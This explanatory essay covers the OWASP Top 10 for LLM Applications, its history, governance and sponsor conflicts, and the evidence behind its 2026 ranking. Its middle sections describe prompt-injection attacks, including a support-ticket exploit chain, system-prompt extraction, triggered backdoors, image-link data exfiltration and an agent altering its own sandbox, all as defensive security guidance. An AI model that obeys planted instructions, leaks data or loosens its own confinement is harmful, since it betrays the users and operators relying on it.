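# The OWASP GenAI Security Project and its Top 10 for LLM Applications

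## What is the OWASP GenAI Security Project, and how did it begin?

The OWASP GenAI Security Project is a volunteer effort that publishes free guidance on securing software built on generative AI. It is part of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community that offers free articles, methods and tools for software security and is supported by a US nonprofit, the OWASP Foundation. The project began in 2023 with a single document, which ranked the ten main security risks of applications that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. This Top 10 for LLM Applications is still the project's best-known work, and the current edition, dated 2026, came out that August.

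The format comes from OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, which probably first appeared in 2003. OWASP gives that date, as does Jeff Williams, who wrote the first web list, in a 2017 post, Contrast Security's *Adding "A7"*. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM project, gives 2001 in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his book on LLM security. That is probably a slip, because OWASP itself began in 2001, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*.

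OWASP calls the web list primarily an awareness document, meant to tell developers what tends to go wrong. Many organisations use it as a standard anyway, and OWASP advises them to treat it as a bare minimum. The list is hard to use as a standard partly because its entries name risks, which testers cannot always test for. For example, "Insecure Design", an entry in the 2021 list, is beyond most forms of testing. The security firm NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) points out that the categories have also grown broader over the years, and that half of them now cover more than 30 catalogued types of weakness each. A company can work through the web list or the LLM list, but it cannot sensibly claim to be certified against either.

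### How an LLM application works

An LLM takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word at a time. Wilson compared it to a phone's autocorrect at a vastly larger scale in The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*. An LLM application is the software that sends text to the model and uses what comes back.

A model's context is everything it receives for one request. For a shop's support chatbot, the context might start with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the customer. Next comes the customer's question, and then perhaps some passages from the shop's returns policy, which the software finds through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software has already converted each passage in a document store into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.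 It converts the question in the same way and copies the nearest passages into the context. The context can also describe tools, which are functions the model may ask the software to run, such as looking up an order or sending an email. An agent is an application in which the model calls tools and takes several steps by itself.

All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. The developer, the customer and the unknown author of a retrieved web page deserve very different amounts of trust, but the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from material it is only meant to read. In version 1.1 of the LLM list, OWASP (2023) gave the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page containing an instruction to disregard the user and delete the user's emails. If the application has a plug-in with access to the mailbox, the model deletes the emails. This is prompt injection, input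 that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

Older software had a similar problem with databases, where attackers typed commands into forms that expected a name or an address. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, and NVISO observes that a developer today almost has to make an extra effort to introduce the flaw. LLMs have no such separation. The 2023 list recommends that developers label outside text by its source, but the model may ignore the label. OWASP therefore told developers in 2023 that no fool-proof prevention exists within the LLM, and its first recommendation was to give the model only as much access as its task requires.

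### A weekend draft and an eight-week plan

In the spring of 2023, Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells application security tools. He found plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organised work on LLMs. He collected the existing papers and blog posts and had ChatGPT summarise them. He then gave it a few entries from the web Top 10 and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in the same form. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, he worked alone on version 0.1 over one weekend.

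He sent the result to Williams, who was Contrast's chief technology officer, and says in the O'Reilly chapter that he did not mention that a machine had generated most of it. Williams told him it was better than the usual first draft of a Top 10 and that he should propose it to OWASP as a project. The Foundation approved the project in May.

Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security vendor, that he had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested. By the second week, 260 had joined the working group, and 170 had attended the opening call. The group gave itself eight weeks to produce a first proper version. Companies were rushing LLM features to market with little guidance, and Wilson worried that the technology would have changed by the time a list planned for the following year came out.

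The group kept little of the first draft. Of the ten titles that ReversingLabs printed, four are plainly recognisable in version 0.5, a preview that OWASP (2023) dated 1 July: prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. The group had dropped "Inadequate AI alignment" and "improper error handling". So the fact that a machine wrote the first draft is a poor argument against the published versions. Members brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 candidate threats, by the project's own count (Infosecurity Magazine reported "over 45"). They cut these to ten in several rounds of voting, and a small team then worked on each entry and put it out for public review.

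Version 1.0 followed on 1 August 2023, roughly on schedule. Paganini (2023) reported it two days later in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* Since the preview, the group had dropped an entry on permissions between plug-ins and added one on model theft. Version 1.1, dated 16 October, kept the same ten titles in the same order.

### From one list to a project

In April 2024, OWASP (2024) announced a wider charter for the group, which would now write for more audiences and cover generative AI beyond LLMs. The warm reception of the group's cybersecurity checklist had encouraged the move. The second edition of the list, dated 2025, came out in November 2024, along with a sponsorship programme.

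The project took its new name the following spring, when OWASP also promoted it to "Flagship", its title for the projects it considers most important. In *Flagship status for two AI projects*, a public email exchange from February 2025, Springett (2025) wrote as vice chair of OWASP's Global Board to ask the committee that reviews projects for its assessment. Scott Clinton, who led the project with Wilson, replied that it was about to become the GenAI Security Project, with the Top 10 as one initiative among several, partly to meet the committee's earlier criticism. A committee member answered that Flagship status was a matter for the board alone, because it involved strategic or political factors that the committee could not see. Springett pointed out that the committee's own charter provided for it to make a recommendation, and said he would put the motion to the board himself.

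OWASP (2025) announced both changes on 26 March 2025. Andrew van der Stock, the Foundation's director, said such promotions were rare and followed a thorough evaluation. Going by the emails, the title shows outsiders how much OWASP values the project, but is weaker evidence that anyone checked the guidance line by line.

### Who runs it, and how they decide

Clinton now chairs the project. Wilson sits on its board and is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names Wilson and Rock Lambros as the leads of the 2026 edition. Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and also runs a consultancy. The Top 10 initiative also has two leaders, Sonu Kumar and Ron F. Del Rosario. Del Rosario heads AI security for a division of the software company SAP. OWASP's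 *Core Team Member* lists other core team members who work for Salesforce, UnitedHealth Group and Cybeats, a supply-chain security firm.

OWASP's *Project Governance* describes a board of directors that approves budgets, settles disputes and appoints leaders, and a core team below it that runs the project day to day. Most decisions are made by "lazy consensus", in which a proposal posted on the project's Slack channel stands if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. Questions of strategy or legal standing need a vote. Anyone may join the discussion, but only the votes of board members, the core team and initiative leaders count.

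A volunteer can earn such a vote by proposing a new initiative. The proposal has to include a version that costs nothing, and the core team and the board approve it by simple majority. Ordinary contributors can't elect or remove board members, though they can persuade the people who do. Sitting board members and the core team elect new directors, a two-thirds majority of the board can remove one, and the board may rewrite the governance rules on its own.

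### Sponsors and the conflict of interest

The Foundation gives the project some operational support, and sponsors pay for additional support. OWASP (2024) named eleven sponsors when the sponsorship programme opened, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, HiddenLayer and Lakera. OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* lists prices from $7,500 a year for a startup at the Silver level to $35,000 for a large company at Gold. If all eleven had paid the top rate, the total would have been only $385,000 a year. According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors get their logo in everything the project produces, joint webinars and access to media partners.

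Many of these companies sell protection against the risks on the list. In OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters*, Straiker advertises security for agentic applications and HiddenLayer advertises a platform that guards machine learning models. The obvious objection is that security departments buy what they need to cover a well-known list, so a vendor gains if its speciality gets an entry, a higher rank or a mention among the remedies. The project's charter adds to the worry by committing it to maintain a catalogue of security tools. After larger firms bought five former sponsors, OWASP (2026) presented the purchases as a sign of how far its frameworks had shaped the market. That inference is doubtful, since big security companies buy small ones all the time, and it is an odd boast for a body that wants to be seen as neutral.

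OWASP replies that sponsorship does not affect governance. The project's written rules give sponsors no seat or vote, but a sponsor's employee can still earn a seat or vote as a contributor, and the rules do not require contributors to sit out decisions that affect their employers. The OWASP Foundation's general *Conflict of Interest* policy does require people to declare conflicts and step away from the discussion. However, its stated purpose is to protect OWASP when it enters into transactions, and it is unclear whether it covers a vote on the wording or rank of a risk.

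OWASP has had this argument before, over the 2017 edition of its web list. The draft contained a new entry, "Insufficient Attack Protection", based on the idea that applications should detect and block attacks as they happen. Contrast Security sold a product that did this, and its co-founder, Williams, was one of the two founding leaders of the Top 10. In *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released*, juerkkil (2017) accused the company of lobbying the entry onto the list. Waratek, a competitor that also stood to gain from the entry, opposed it and warned that even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility. Williams replied that more than 20 vendors sold such products and that Contrast earned far more from old entries such as SQL injection. The employee who oversaw OWASP's projects wrote in OWASP (2017) that he had seen no violation of the rules.

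Nobody proved the charge, but the final list left out the entry and the rules changed. New leaders took over in May 2017. That November, OWASP (2017) reported that the web project would always have at least two unrelated leaders, publish the data behind its ranking, and let practitioners choose up to two entries through a survey. The LLM project's governance rules do not require two unrelated leaders, although Wilson and Lambros, who work for different companies, would meet that requirement.

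No public evidence shows that a sponsor changed an entry in the LLM list, and a few facts count against the suspicion that one did. Prompt injection ranked first throughout 2023, before the project had sold any sponsorship. The remedies that version 1.1 proposed for it were mostly design choices, such as asking the user to approve a sensitive action, which a developer can build without buying anything. However, although the early list had no sponsors' money behind it, security companies were among its contributors from the start. *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, a detailed critique by rharang, a practitioner who had worked on the previous edition, found overlapping entries and remedies that did not fit the threats, and did not mention sponsors. These look like the faults of a large committee, but rharang had no part in drafting the 2025 edition and could not have seen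 any pressure from sponsors.

In the 2026 edition, Excessive Agency, the risk of giving an AI system more power than its task needs, rose to third place. Lambros, who co-led the edition, works for Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. In the press release from OWASP (2026), Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury welcomed the new rank and said it showed enterprises where to start. He also said that expert opinion and the record of real incidents agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. If the incidents bear him out, the entry belongs near the top even though Zenity may profit from it.

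## What are the ten risks, and how does each cause harm?

The 2026 edition describes each risk and gives attack scenarios and remedies for it. Each risk has an identifier, from LLM01:2026 to LLM10:2026, which security testers cite in their reports. The risks overlap, and a single attack often involves several.

### Prompt injection (LLM01)

A direct prompt injection comes from the person using the application. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to promise a refund that its system prompt forbids, even without meaning any harm.

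In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the application will later read it, such as a wiki page, the title of a bug report or the response of an outside tool. The attacker never has to log in. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, explains that the assistant reads the text while running with the victim's access and follows the attacker's instructions. Ramdan's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* gives the example of EchoLeak, a "zero-click" exploit against Microsoft Copilot, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything.

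People can't reliably spot such text because some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model. According to the software company Respan, the 2026 edition now also covers instructions hidden in images and audio files. A filter that scans only text will miss these. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from Invicti, which sells security testing software, calls this route "mostly undefended".

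Some applications save notes from one conversation for use in the next. If an injection gets into those notes, or into the document store that a RAG system searches, it can affect every later session that retrieves it until someone finds the planted text and deletes it.

The main remedy is to expect some injections to succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP wants developers to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

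### Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02)

Sensitive information disclosure occurs when an application exposes confidential data to someone with no right to see it. Users may enter personal details or passwords that later appear in answers to other people. Models also memorise parts of their training data. According to HackerDNA, OWASP cites a November 2023 attack in which prompts built on a repeated token made OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo output more than 10,000 memorised training examples, at a cost of about $200.

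Most leaks are more ordinary than that. For example, a company connects its assistant to a shared drive without noticing that the drive contains a salary spreadsheet, and the search, working normally, returns salaries to employees who shouldn't see them. The company can prevent this by letting the assistant retrieve only files that the person asking is allowed to open, and by leaving out files the assistant doesn't need. Checking the final answer is not enough, because data can also leak through logs, the details the model passes to a tool, or even the timing of a response.

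### Excessive agency (LLM03)

An application has excessive agency when a bad output from the model can lead to a damaging action. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, applies the term regardless of what caused the bad output, which could be a prompt injection, a compromised tool, another agent, or an innocent request that the model misunderstood.

OWASP names three root causes, which can all occur in an assistant that helps staff with their documents:

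- **Excessive functionality:** The assistant only needs to read documents, but the developer installed a ready-made tool that can also delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** The tool is meant to open the current user's files, but it logs in through an account that can open everybody's.
- **Excessive autonomy:** Users do want the assistant to delete old files, but it deletes them without asking for confirmation.

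Each needs its own fix. An assistant without the delete function can still read a colleague's files, and one whose tool logs in as the current user can still delete all of that user's work. OWASP therefore recommends giving the model as few tools as possible, cutting each tool down to the functions the task requires, and limiting its permissions. For example, an assistant that never needs to fetch web pages should not have a tool for fetching them. Software outside the model should also hold any high-impact action until a person approves it.

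HackerDNA says that the flaw that testers find most often is a tool connected to an account with far more access than the feature needs. Security teams already know how to correct this ordinary mistake. But Mend.io, which sells application security tools, points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that security teams first have to find out which AI components their company is running, and that few large companies have a reliable inventory.

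Lists of permitted commands offer weaker protection than they appear to. In a talk, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP, described attacks that such a list made easier because it already approved the commands the attacker needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A command can be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another, so the list also has to restrict what the command may act on.

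### Supply chain (LLM04) and data and model poisoning (LLM05)

Developers build LLM applications from other people's models, datasets, software packages and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour). An attacker who tampers with one of these components can affect every application that uses it. For example, some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Safer formats reduce this risk, but an attacker can still build a backdoor into the model's own calculations.

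A newer variant exploits coding assistants, which sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Attackers register these plausible names in advance, so a developer who follows the recommendation installs malicious code. OWASP calls this slopsquatting. The main defence against supply chain attacks is to check where each component came from, who has handled it and whether anyone has altered it.

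In poisoning, an adversary corrupts the data or the model itself, so that the harmful behaviour is built in. If a shop regularly retrains its recommendation model on customer reviews, a seller could post thousands of fake reviews that teach the model to favour the seller's goods. A poisoned model may also behave normally until a particular phrase appears, so it can pass the shop's tests. Developers have to recheck the data and retrain the model, or replace it, because they can't patch it like ordinary software. Screening data before it enters training or the document store takes much less work.

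Supply chain risk and poisoning are easy to confuse because a downloaded model with a backdoor is an example of both. Supply chain risk comes from relying on outside components, including those with faults unrelated to training, such as a malicious software package. Poisoning can happen entirely inside a company's own process, as with the shop that collected the fake reviews itself.

### Unbounded consumption (LLM06)

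If an application doesn't properly limit how much work its model does, an attacker can make the application unavailable to others, run up its owner's bill or collect enough answers to build a copy of the model. OWASP now stresses that a request can cost the company more than it costs the attacker. The gap is widest with reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and with agents, which may turn one request into dozens of model calls.

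Suppose a company limits each user to ten requests a minute and pays its model provider $5 per million tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for. A simple question uses 2,000 tokens and costs one cent, so a user who sent ten every minute would cost the company $144 a day. An attacker could stay within the same limit but write requests that each make an agent call the model 40 times, using 20,000 tokens per call. Each call would cost ten cents and each request $4, so ten requests a minute would cost the company $57,600 a day.

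Developers therefore need to limit tokens and spending as well as the number of requests, and to stop agents that run for too long. With a cap of $500 a day per user, the attack would end after 125 requests, or twelve and a half minutes. A cap shared by all users would also protect the budget, but the attacker could use it up and lock everyone else out.

### Misinformation (LLM07)

A model can produce a false or incomplete answer that is credible enough for a person or another program to act on, even when no attacker is involved. Invicti describes a developer's assistant that reports a serious vulnerability that does not exist, after which an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant had been able to change the live system, it might have broken something that worked while trying to fix the nonexistent vulnerability.

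According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends that developers base answers on authoritative, current sources and have the application verify claims before it acts on them. Limiting permissions helps less here than with most of the other risks, because an assistant with no tools can still give a doctor or a lawyer a false summary.

### Hidden context exposure (LLM08)

The hidden context is everything the model receives that users are not meant to see, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, and internal policy text the application has retrieved. Attackers may get the model to repeat it, or they may piece it together from the model's answers.

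The harm from an exposed system prompt depends on what the developer put in it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a support chatbot whose system prompt contains the code for premium customers. An attacker extracts the code and uses it to get premium service. The developer's real mistake was to accept the code as proof of membership instead of having the application check the customer's account. SecureFlag rates the severity from informational, for a prompt with no secrets, to critical, for one that contains passwords or is used in place of access control.

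OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the model's context. Developers should therefore keep passwords and keys out of it and enforce access rules in separate software.

Sensitive information disclosure depends on what kind of data leaks, while hidden context exposure covers one place it can leak from. A leaked customer record is normally just sensitive information disclosure. A leaked tool description may contain nothing confidential and still help an attacker write a better injection. If the system prompt contains a password, leaking the password is an example of both risks.

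### Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09)

Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the part of an application that searches by similarity, as in RAG and some kinds of agent memory. An attacker may plant a document whose embedding lies close to those of common questions, so that the search keeps retrieving it. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct some of a text from its embedding.

An index shared by several companies can also leak information between them. The software often searches everyone's documents first, then removes those the user isn't allowed to see. A customer who searches for a rumoured merger might never receive a rival's file, but could still infer that a matching file exists from the number of results, their scores or the delay. An SC Media article produced with OWASP notes that this can happen even when authentication controls are in place.

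Ordinary login flaws increase the risk. HackerDNA reports that OWASP cites one in the vector database Milvus and one in RAGFlow, a tool for building RAG systems, both rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The main remedy is to use a database that applies each user's permissions during the search.

### Improper output handling (LLM10)

Developers know not to trust what users type, but they sometimes pass a model's output straight to other software. If a web page displays an answer without neutralising any code in it, that code can run in the reader's browser. Running a database query or system command written by the model can do similar damage. Most of the remedies are standard, such as converting the output into a safe form for its destination and sending values to a database separately from the commands.

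Images are a less obvious danger. Many chat windows load pictures automatically, so a manipulated model can write an image link that points to an attacker's server and contains private data in its address. When the window loads the picture, it sends that data to the attacker. An application can prevent this by loading images only from trusted sites.

### How the risks combine

In a diagram in the 2026 edition, OWASP also sorts the risks by their part in an attack. It puts entry points in the outer ring, amplifiers in the middle and three final impacts at the centre. The amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. They seldom start an attack, but they can turn a wrong answer into a leak or a destructive action. Of the other six risks, prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are naturally entry points, while disclosure,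 unbounded consumption and misinformation are harms in themselves.

OWASP draws the amplifiers with dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. For instance, an attack may begin with a compromised tool. Some supply chain attacks also skip the middle ring and cause harm directly.

Attacks generally move from an entry point towards an impact, but OWASP advises defenders to start from the impact and work back. A team would first decide which impact it most needs to prevent, and then look for the routes that lead to it. A bank may worry most about disclosure of sensitive information, and the owner of a free public chatbot about the bill for running it.

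One attack in the 2026 edition uses a channel that staff trust although outsiders can write to it, such as a support ticket. The passage, which appears in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, describes planted text that makes an assistant use its user's higher level of access. Suppose a company gives its support staff an assistant that can search customer records and answer tickets. The attack could then go as follows:

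| Step | Risk | Control that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker files a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. An employee asks for a summary, and the model follows the instructions. | Prompt injection (indirect) | Summarise tickets in a separate session that has no tools. |
| The assistant uses the employee's permissions to search every customer's records. | Excessive agency (permissions) | Let the database return only the records of the customer who filed the ticket. |
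| The assistant copies the records into a reply and sends it without asking. | Excessive agency (autonomy) | Hold every reply until the employee approves it. |
| The attacker receives the records. | Sensitive information disclosure | Block replies that contain other customers' data. |

If the attacker had already extracted the tool descriptions through hidden context exposure, the planted text could name the right search tool. If the employee had to approve replies, the attacker might instead try an image link, which would send the data as soon as the summary appeared on the employee's screen. Approving replies would not prevent that, but the database restriction would still protect the other customers.

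The 2026 edition includes a quick check for this kind of danger, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at serious risk if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The support assistant can do all three. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete records on an attacker's orders, so HackerDNA goes too far in claiming that removing any one of the three conditions closes off the serious attacks. Fogel calls the check a helpful rule of thumb and, as Poireault reports, says that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the conditions.

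### Why OWASP recommends containment

The edition's central advice, which Invicti quotes, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool the model.

This is because the model's context mixes instructions and data, without the separation that protects databases. Developers also can't simply train the model to ignore instructions. The browser company Brave observes in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* that attackers exploit the same tendency to follow instructions that makes a model useful. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every remedy therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero".

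A low chance of success per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of injections and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A second model that checks the first would help, but attackers can manipulate that model too. If the assistant's database account lacks permission to delete records, no text the model reads can make it delete them through that account. Wilson made the same point when OWASP released the edition, calling for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do. A system prompt telling the model to be careful is not an enforceable control.

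Filters still help because they reduce the number of attacks that the other controls must withstand. Containment also makes an assistant less useful, since one that can only draft emails saves less time than one that sends them. The model must also be unable to change the controls. Fogel described cases in which an agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to confine it.

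## How is the ranking made, and does the evidence support it?

OWASP has changed the order of the ten risks in both new editions since 2023. It used to rank them purely by practitioners' judgement, but in 2026 it also counted publicly reported incidents. These supported some of the voters' choices but not the most prominent one, prompt injection, which would not have made the list on incidents alone.

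### What changed between editions

The table follows each risk through the three editions. Names in brackets are the ones OWASP used at the time.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 (training data poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
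| Unbounded consumption | 4 (model denial of service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 (system prompt leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 (insecure output handling) | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

The 2025 edition added system prompt leakage and vector and embedding weaknesses, and dropped insecure plugin design and model theft as separate entries. Insecure plugin design was about plug-ins with unsafe inputs or weak access control. Plug-ins were an early kind of tool, so excessive agency now covers many of the same risks. Copying a model by collecting its answers now counts as unbounded consumption. Overreliance became misinformation. *Day 6｜OWASP LLM Top 10 對照 GCP Security 控制項* (Fngi, 2026) describes this as a shift from users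 who trust the model too much to the false statements themselves.

The 2026 edition kept the same ten categories and renamed only system prompt leakage, but it covers them in far more detail. Citadelo (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, counts 122 pages, up from 46. Excessive agency rose in the ranking, though NTTデータ先端技術 notes that its entry gained little new text, and concludes that a danger OWASP had already described is now appearing in practice.

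Some press coverage doesn't match the table. Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list, although it rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four. Citadelo, which tests companies' security, gets this right. ReversingLabs quotes an engineer who dates the first list to 2024, a year late. It also applies a comment by Advait Patel, who created the security tool OWASP DockSec, to vector weaknesses, when the comment was plainly about improper output handling. Patel said that output handling fell because everything above it had become more urgent. If he is right, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses must have become more urgent too, even though both fell a place while overtaking output handling.

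The identifiers follow the ranks, so "LLM06" without a year in a tester's report could mean sensitive information disclosure (2023), excessive agency (2025) or unbounded consumption (2026). Readers can also easily pick up the wrong edition. OWASP (2026) put the 2026 list on a resource page dated 3 August, but on 12 August the project's main Top 10 page still presented the 2025 list as the latest, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a walkthrough on a Taiwanese developer site.

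### From votes to incidents

For the 2023 list, members proposed threats and voted in several rounds. OWASP credited version 1.1 to a team of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of whom contributed actively. The experts were volunteers, so they were not a representative sample of the people who build or attack LLM applications. But the group had little other evidence to use. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out, and that 2026 was the first time the group had enough data "to really weigh into the decision making".

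The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories based on their text. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail for the classifiers to sort. The final ranking gave the practitioners' vote about 75% of the weight and these incidents about 25%.

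The project's leaders defended these weights by arguing that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' judgement. That is a reasonable worry about a first attempt. By contrast, OWASP's web Top 10 has since 2017 drawn most of its entries from data and at most two from a survey of practitioners. The web project has had far longer to collect data, so the LLM project might reasonably give incident data more weight as that data improves.

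OWASP's press release and ReversingLabs' account say that hundreds of experts took part, but they don't give the exact number of voters, the scoring formula or the classifiers' error rate. The error rate matters because the categories overlap so much that two careful people could easily sort the same incident differently. To check the classifiers, several people could label a few hundred randomly chosen incidents by hand and compare their labels with each other's and with the classifiers'.

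The ranking is also uncertain because the classifiers could not sort 1,075 incidents. The other 6,639 average about 664 for each of ten categories, so the order could change if many of the unsorted incidents belong to one category. This could happen if, for instance, companies tend to describe injection flaws in only a line or two.

### Why a simple average would not put prompt injection first

The obvious way to combine the two rankings is to average each risk's ranks, with three-quarters of the weight on the vote. Suppose, hypothetically, that prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth on incidents, while sensitive information disclosure came second in both:

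- **Prompt injection:** 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- **Sensitive information disclosure:** 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2

The lower average ranks higher, so disclosure would take first place, and the exact ranks hardly affect that result. Prompt injection missed the top ten on incidents, so its average could not be better than 3.5. Citadelo reports that the vote and the incident data fully matched on disclosure, near the top of the list. If both ranked it second or third, its average would be 2 or 3, which would place it above prompt injection.

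OWASP must therefore have done something else. According to ReversingLabs, the leaders said that the incident data can move an entry by a "tier" when the vote and the evidence differ widely, but can't rewrite the list by itself, and that this balance determined every final rank. That could work if the project averaged scores instead of ranks. Suppose prompt injection scored 95 out of 100 in the vote and disclosure scored 70, while they scored 2 and 20 on the incident data. The combined scores would be 71.75 and 57.5, so prompt injection would rank higher because of its large lead in the vote.

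Invicti, however, says that the defense effect is the main reason prompt injection kept first place. That sounds more like a decision to discount the incidents for this one entry than a formula applied to every entry, and such an exception needs its own justification. Invicti also says that the incident data shifted entries in both cases where it clashed with the vote. The data can't have shifted prompt injection, which came first in both the vote and the final list.

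If prompt injection missed the top ten on incidents, at least ten other categories ranked above it. The list has only nine other risks, so OWASP left out at least one category with a stronger incident record than the risk it ranked first.

### Is the defense effect real?

Infosecurity Magazine quotes the edition's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, because a bank that blocked a thousand injections in a month would have no breach to disclose, and nobody would add those attempts to a vulnerability database.

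But a low count could also have other causes. A victim may never notice that a planted sentence caused an assistant to leak a file. A company that notices can often fix its chatbot without telling anyone. Criminals may find stolen passwords easier to use than planted sentences. Or the incidents may already be in the record, filed under the harm they caused.

The defense effect also fits poorly with the rest of the edition, where readers are advised to assume that attackers will fool the model. Wilson told ReversingLabs that model providers keep improving resistance to injection but that attackers' techniques are advancing faster. In June 2026, Poireault reported that Fogel, of Pillar Security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". If they are right, the count must be low because of containment rather than the models' own resistance. Yet excessive agency, which is largely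 a failure of containment, ranks high on incidents. If only mature companies contain their assistants well, the others should be producing many injection incidents.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- **Attempts and successes:** Companies could publish how many injections they detect and how many get past each control. The defense effect predicts many attempts and few successes.
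- **Weaker defences:** Companies with poor controls should suffer many more injection incidents than similar companies with good ones. If both have few, defence is probably not the reason.
- **Root causes:** OWASP could take a sample of incidents filed under other risks and check how many began with an injection. A large share would mean that the low count is mostly a result of how the project sorted them.
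- **Tests of live applications:** If authorised testers usually succeed against well-defended companies, real attacks are either going unreported or not being tried.

Tests of models alone would not be enough. A measured success rate depends on the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapts to each failure, and what counts as success. A test that ends when the model repeats a planted phrase will give a higher rate than one in which the attacker has to steal a file. The test may also leave out the permissions and approval steps that protect a real application. Wilson, Fogel and Citadelo all said in 2026 that no current defence is reliable, but these are expert opinions given without success rates. Citadelo also says that attackers are exploiting prompt injection less and less often in live systems. The incident ranking can't support that claim, because a low rank in one year doesn't show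 a trend.

My main objection is that this explanation would justify the vote whatever the count was. A high count would have confirmed that prompt injection belonged first, and OWASP reads a low count as a sign of good defence. It could excuse low counts for other entries in the same way. Web developers have decades of practice in neutralising unsafe output, for example, so a low count for improper output handling might also reflect good defences. In the press release, Wilson described the incidents as a way of testing the community's expertise. The incident count for prompt injection went against the voters' ranking, but prompt injection stayed first.

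Prompt injection may still deserve first place because it affects every application that reads untrusted text and can lead to most of the other harms on the list. These are good arguments, but they are based on how LLMs work, and the incident record provides little additional support.

### Misinformation and the limits of counting

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top on incidents, and it finished seventh. A weighted average would explain this well. If it came ninth in the vote and second on incidents, and the vote had three-quarters of the weight, its average would be 7.25. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list, which seems inconsistent with prompt injection's gap of at least ten places.

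Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Mend.io argues that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, so they overlook failures in which the model was simply wrong and something downstream relied on its answer. That seems right but incomplete, since security engineers may also know that false answers are common but consider them the product team's problem.

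Reporting bias could explain both disagreements. A court's reprimand of a lawyer who cites invented cases is usually public, but a company that finds malicious instructions in its own wiki has good reason to delete them quietly. Even if both kinds of incident happened equally often, a public record would contain many more cases of misinformation.

The choice of databases also affects the ranking. A vulnerability database lists flaws in particular products, so it will rarely include a chatbot's false answer. Most of the misinformation cases therefore probably came from the AI-harm database, and a larger or smaller share of records from that source would have changed the ranking. In its press release, OWASP calls the whole collection "real-world AI security incidents", but a disclosed flaw may never have been exploited, and a false answer may not involve a security breach.

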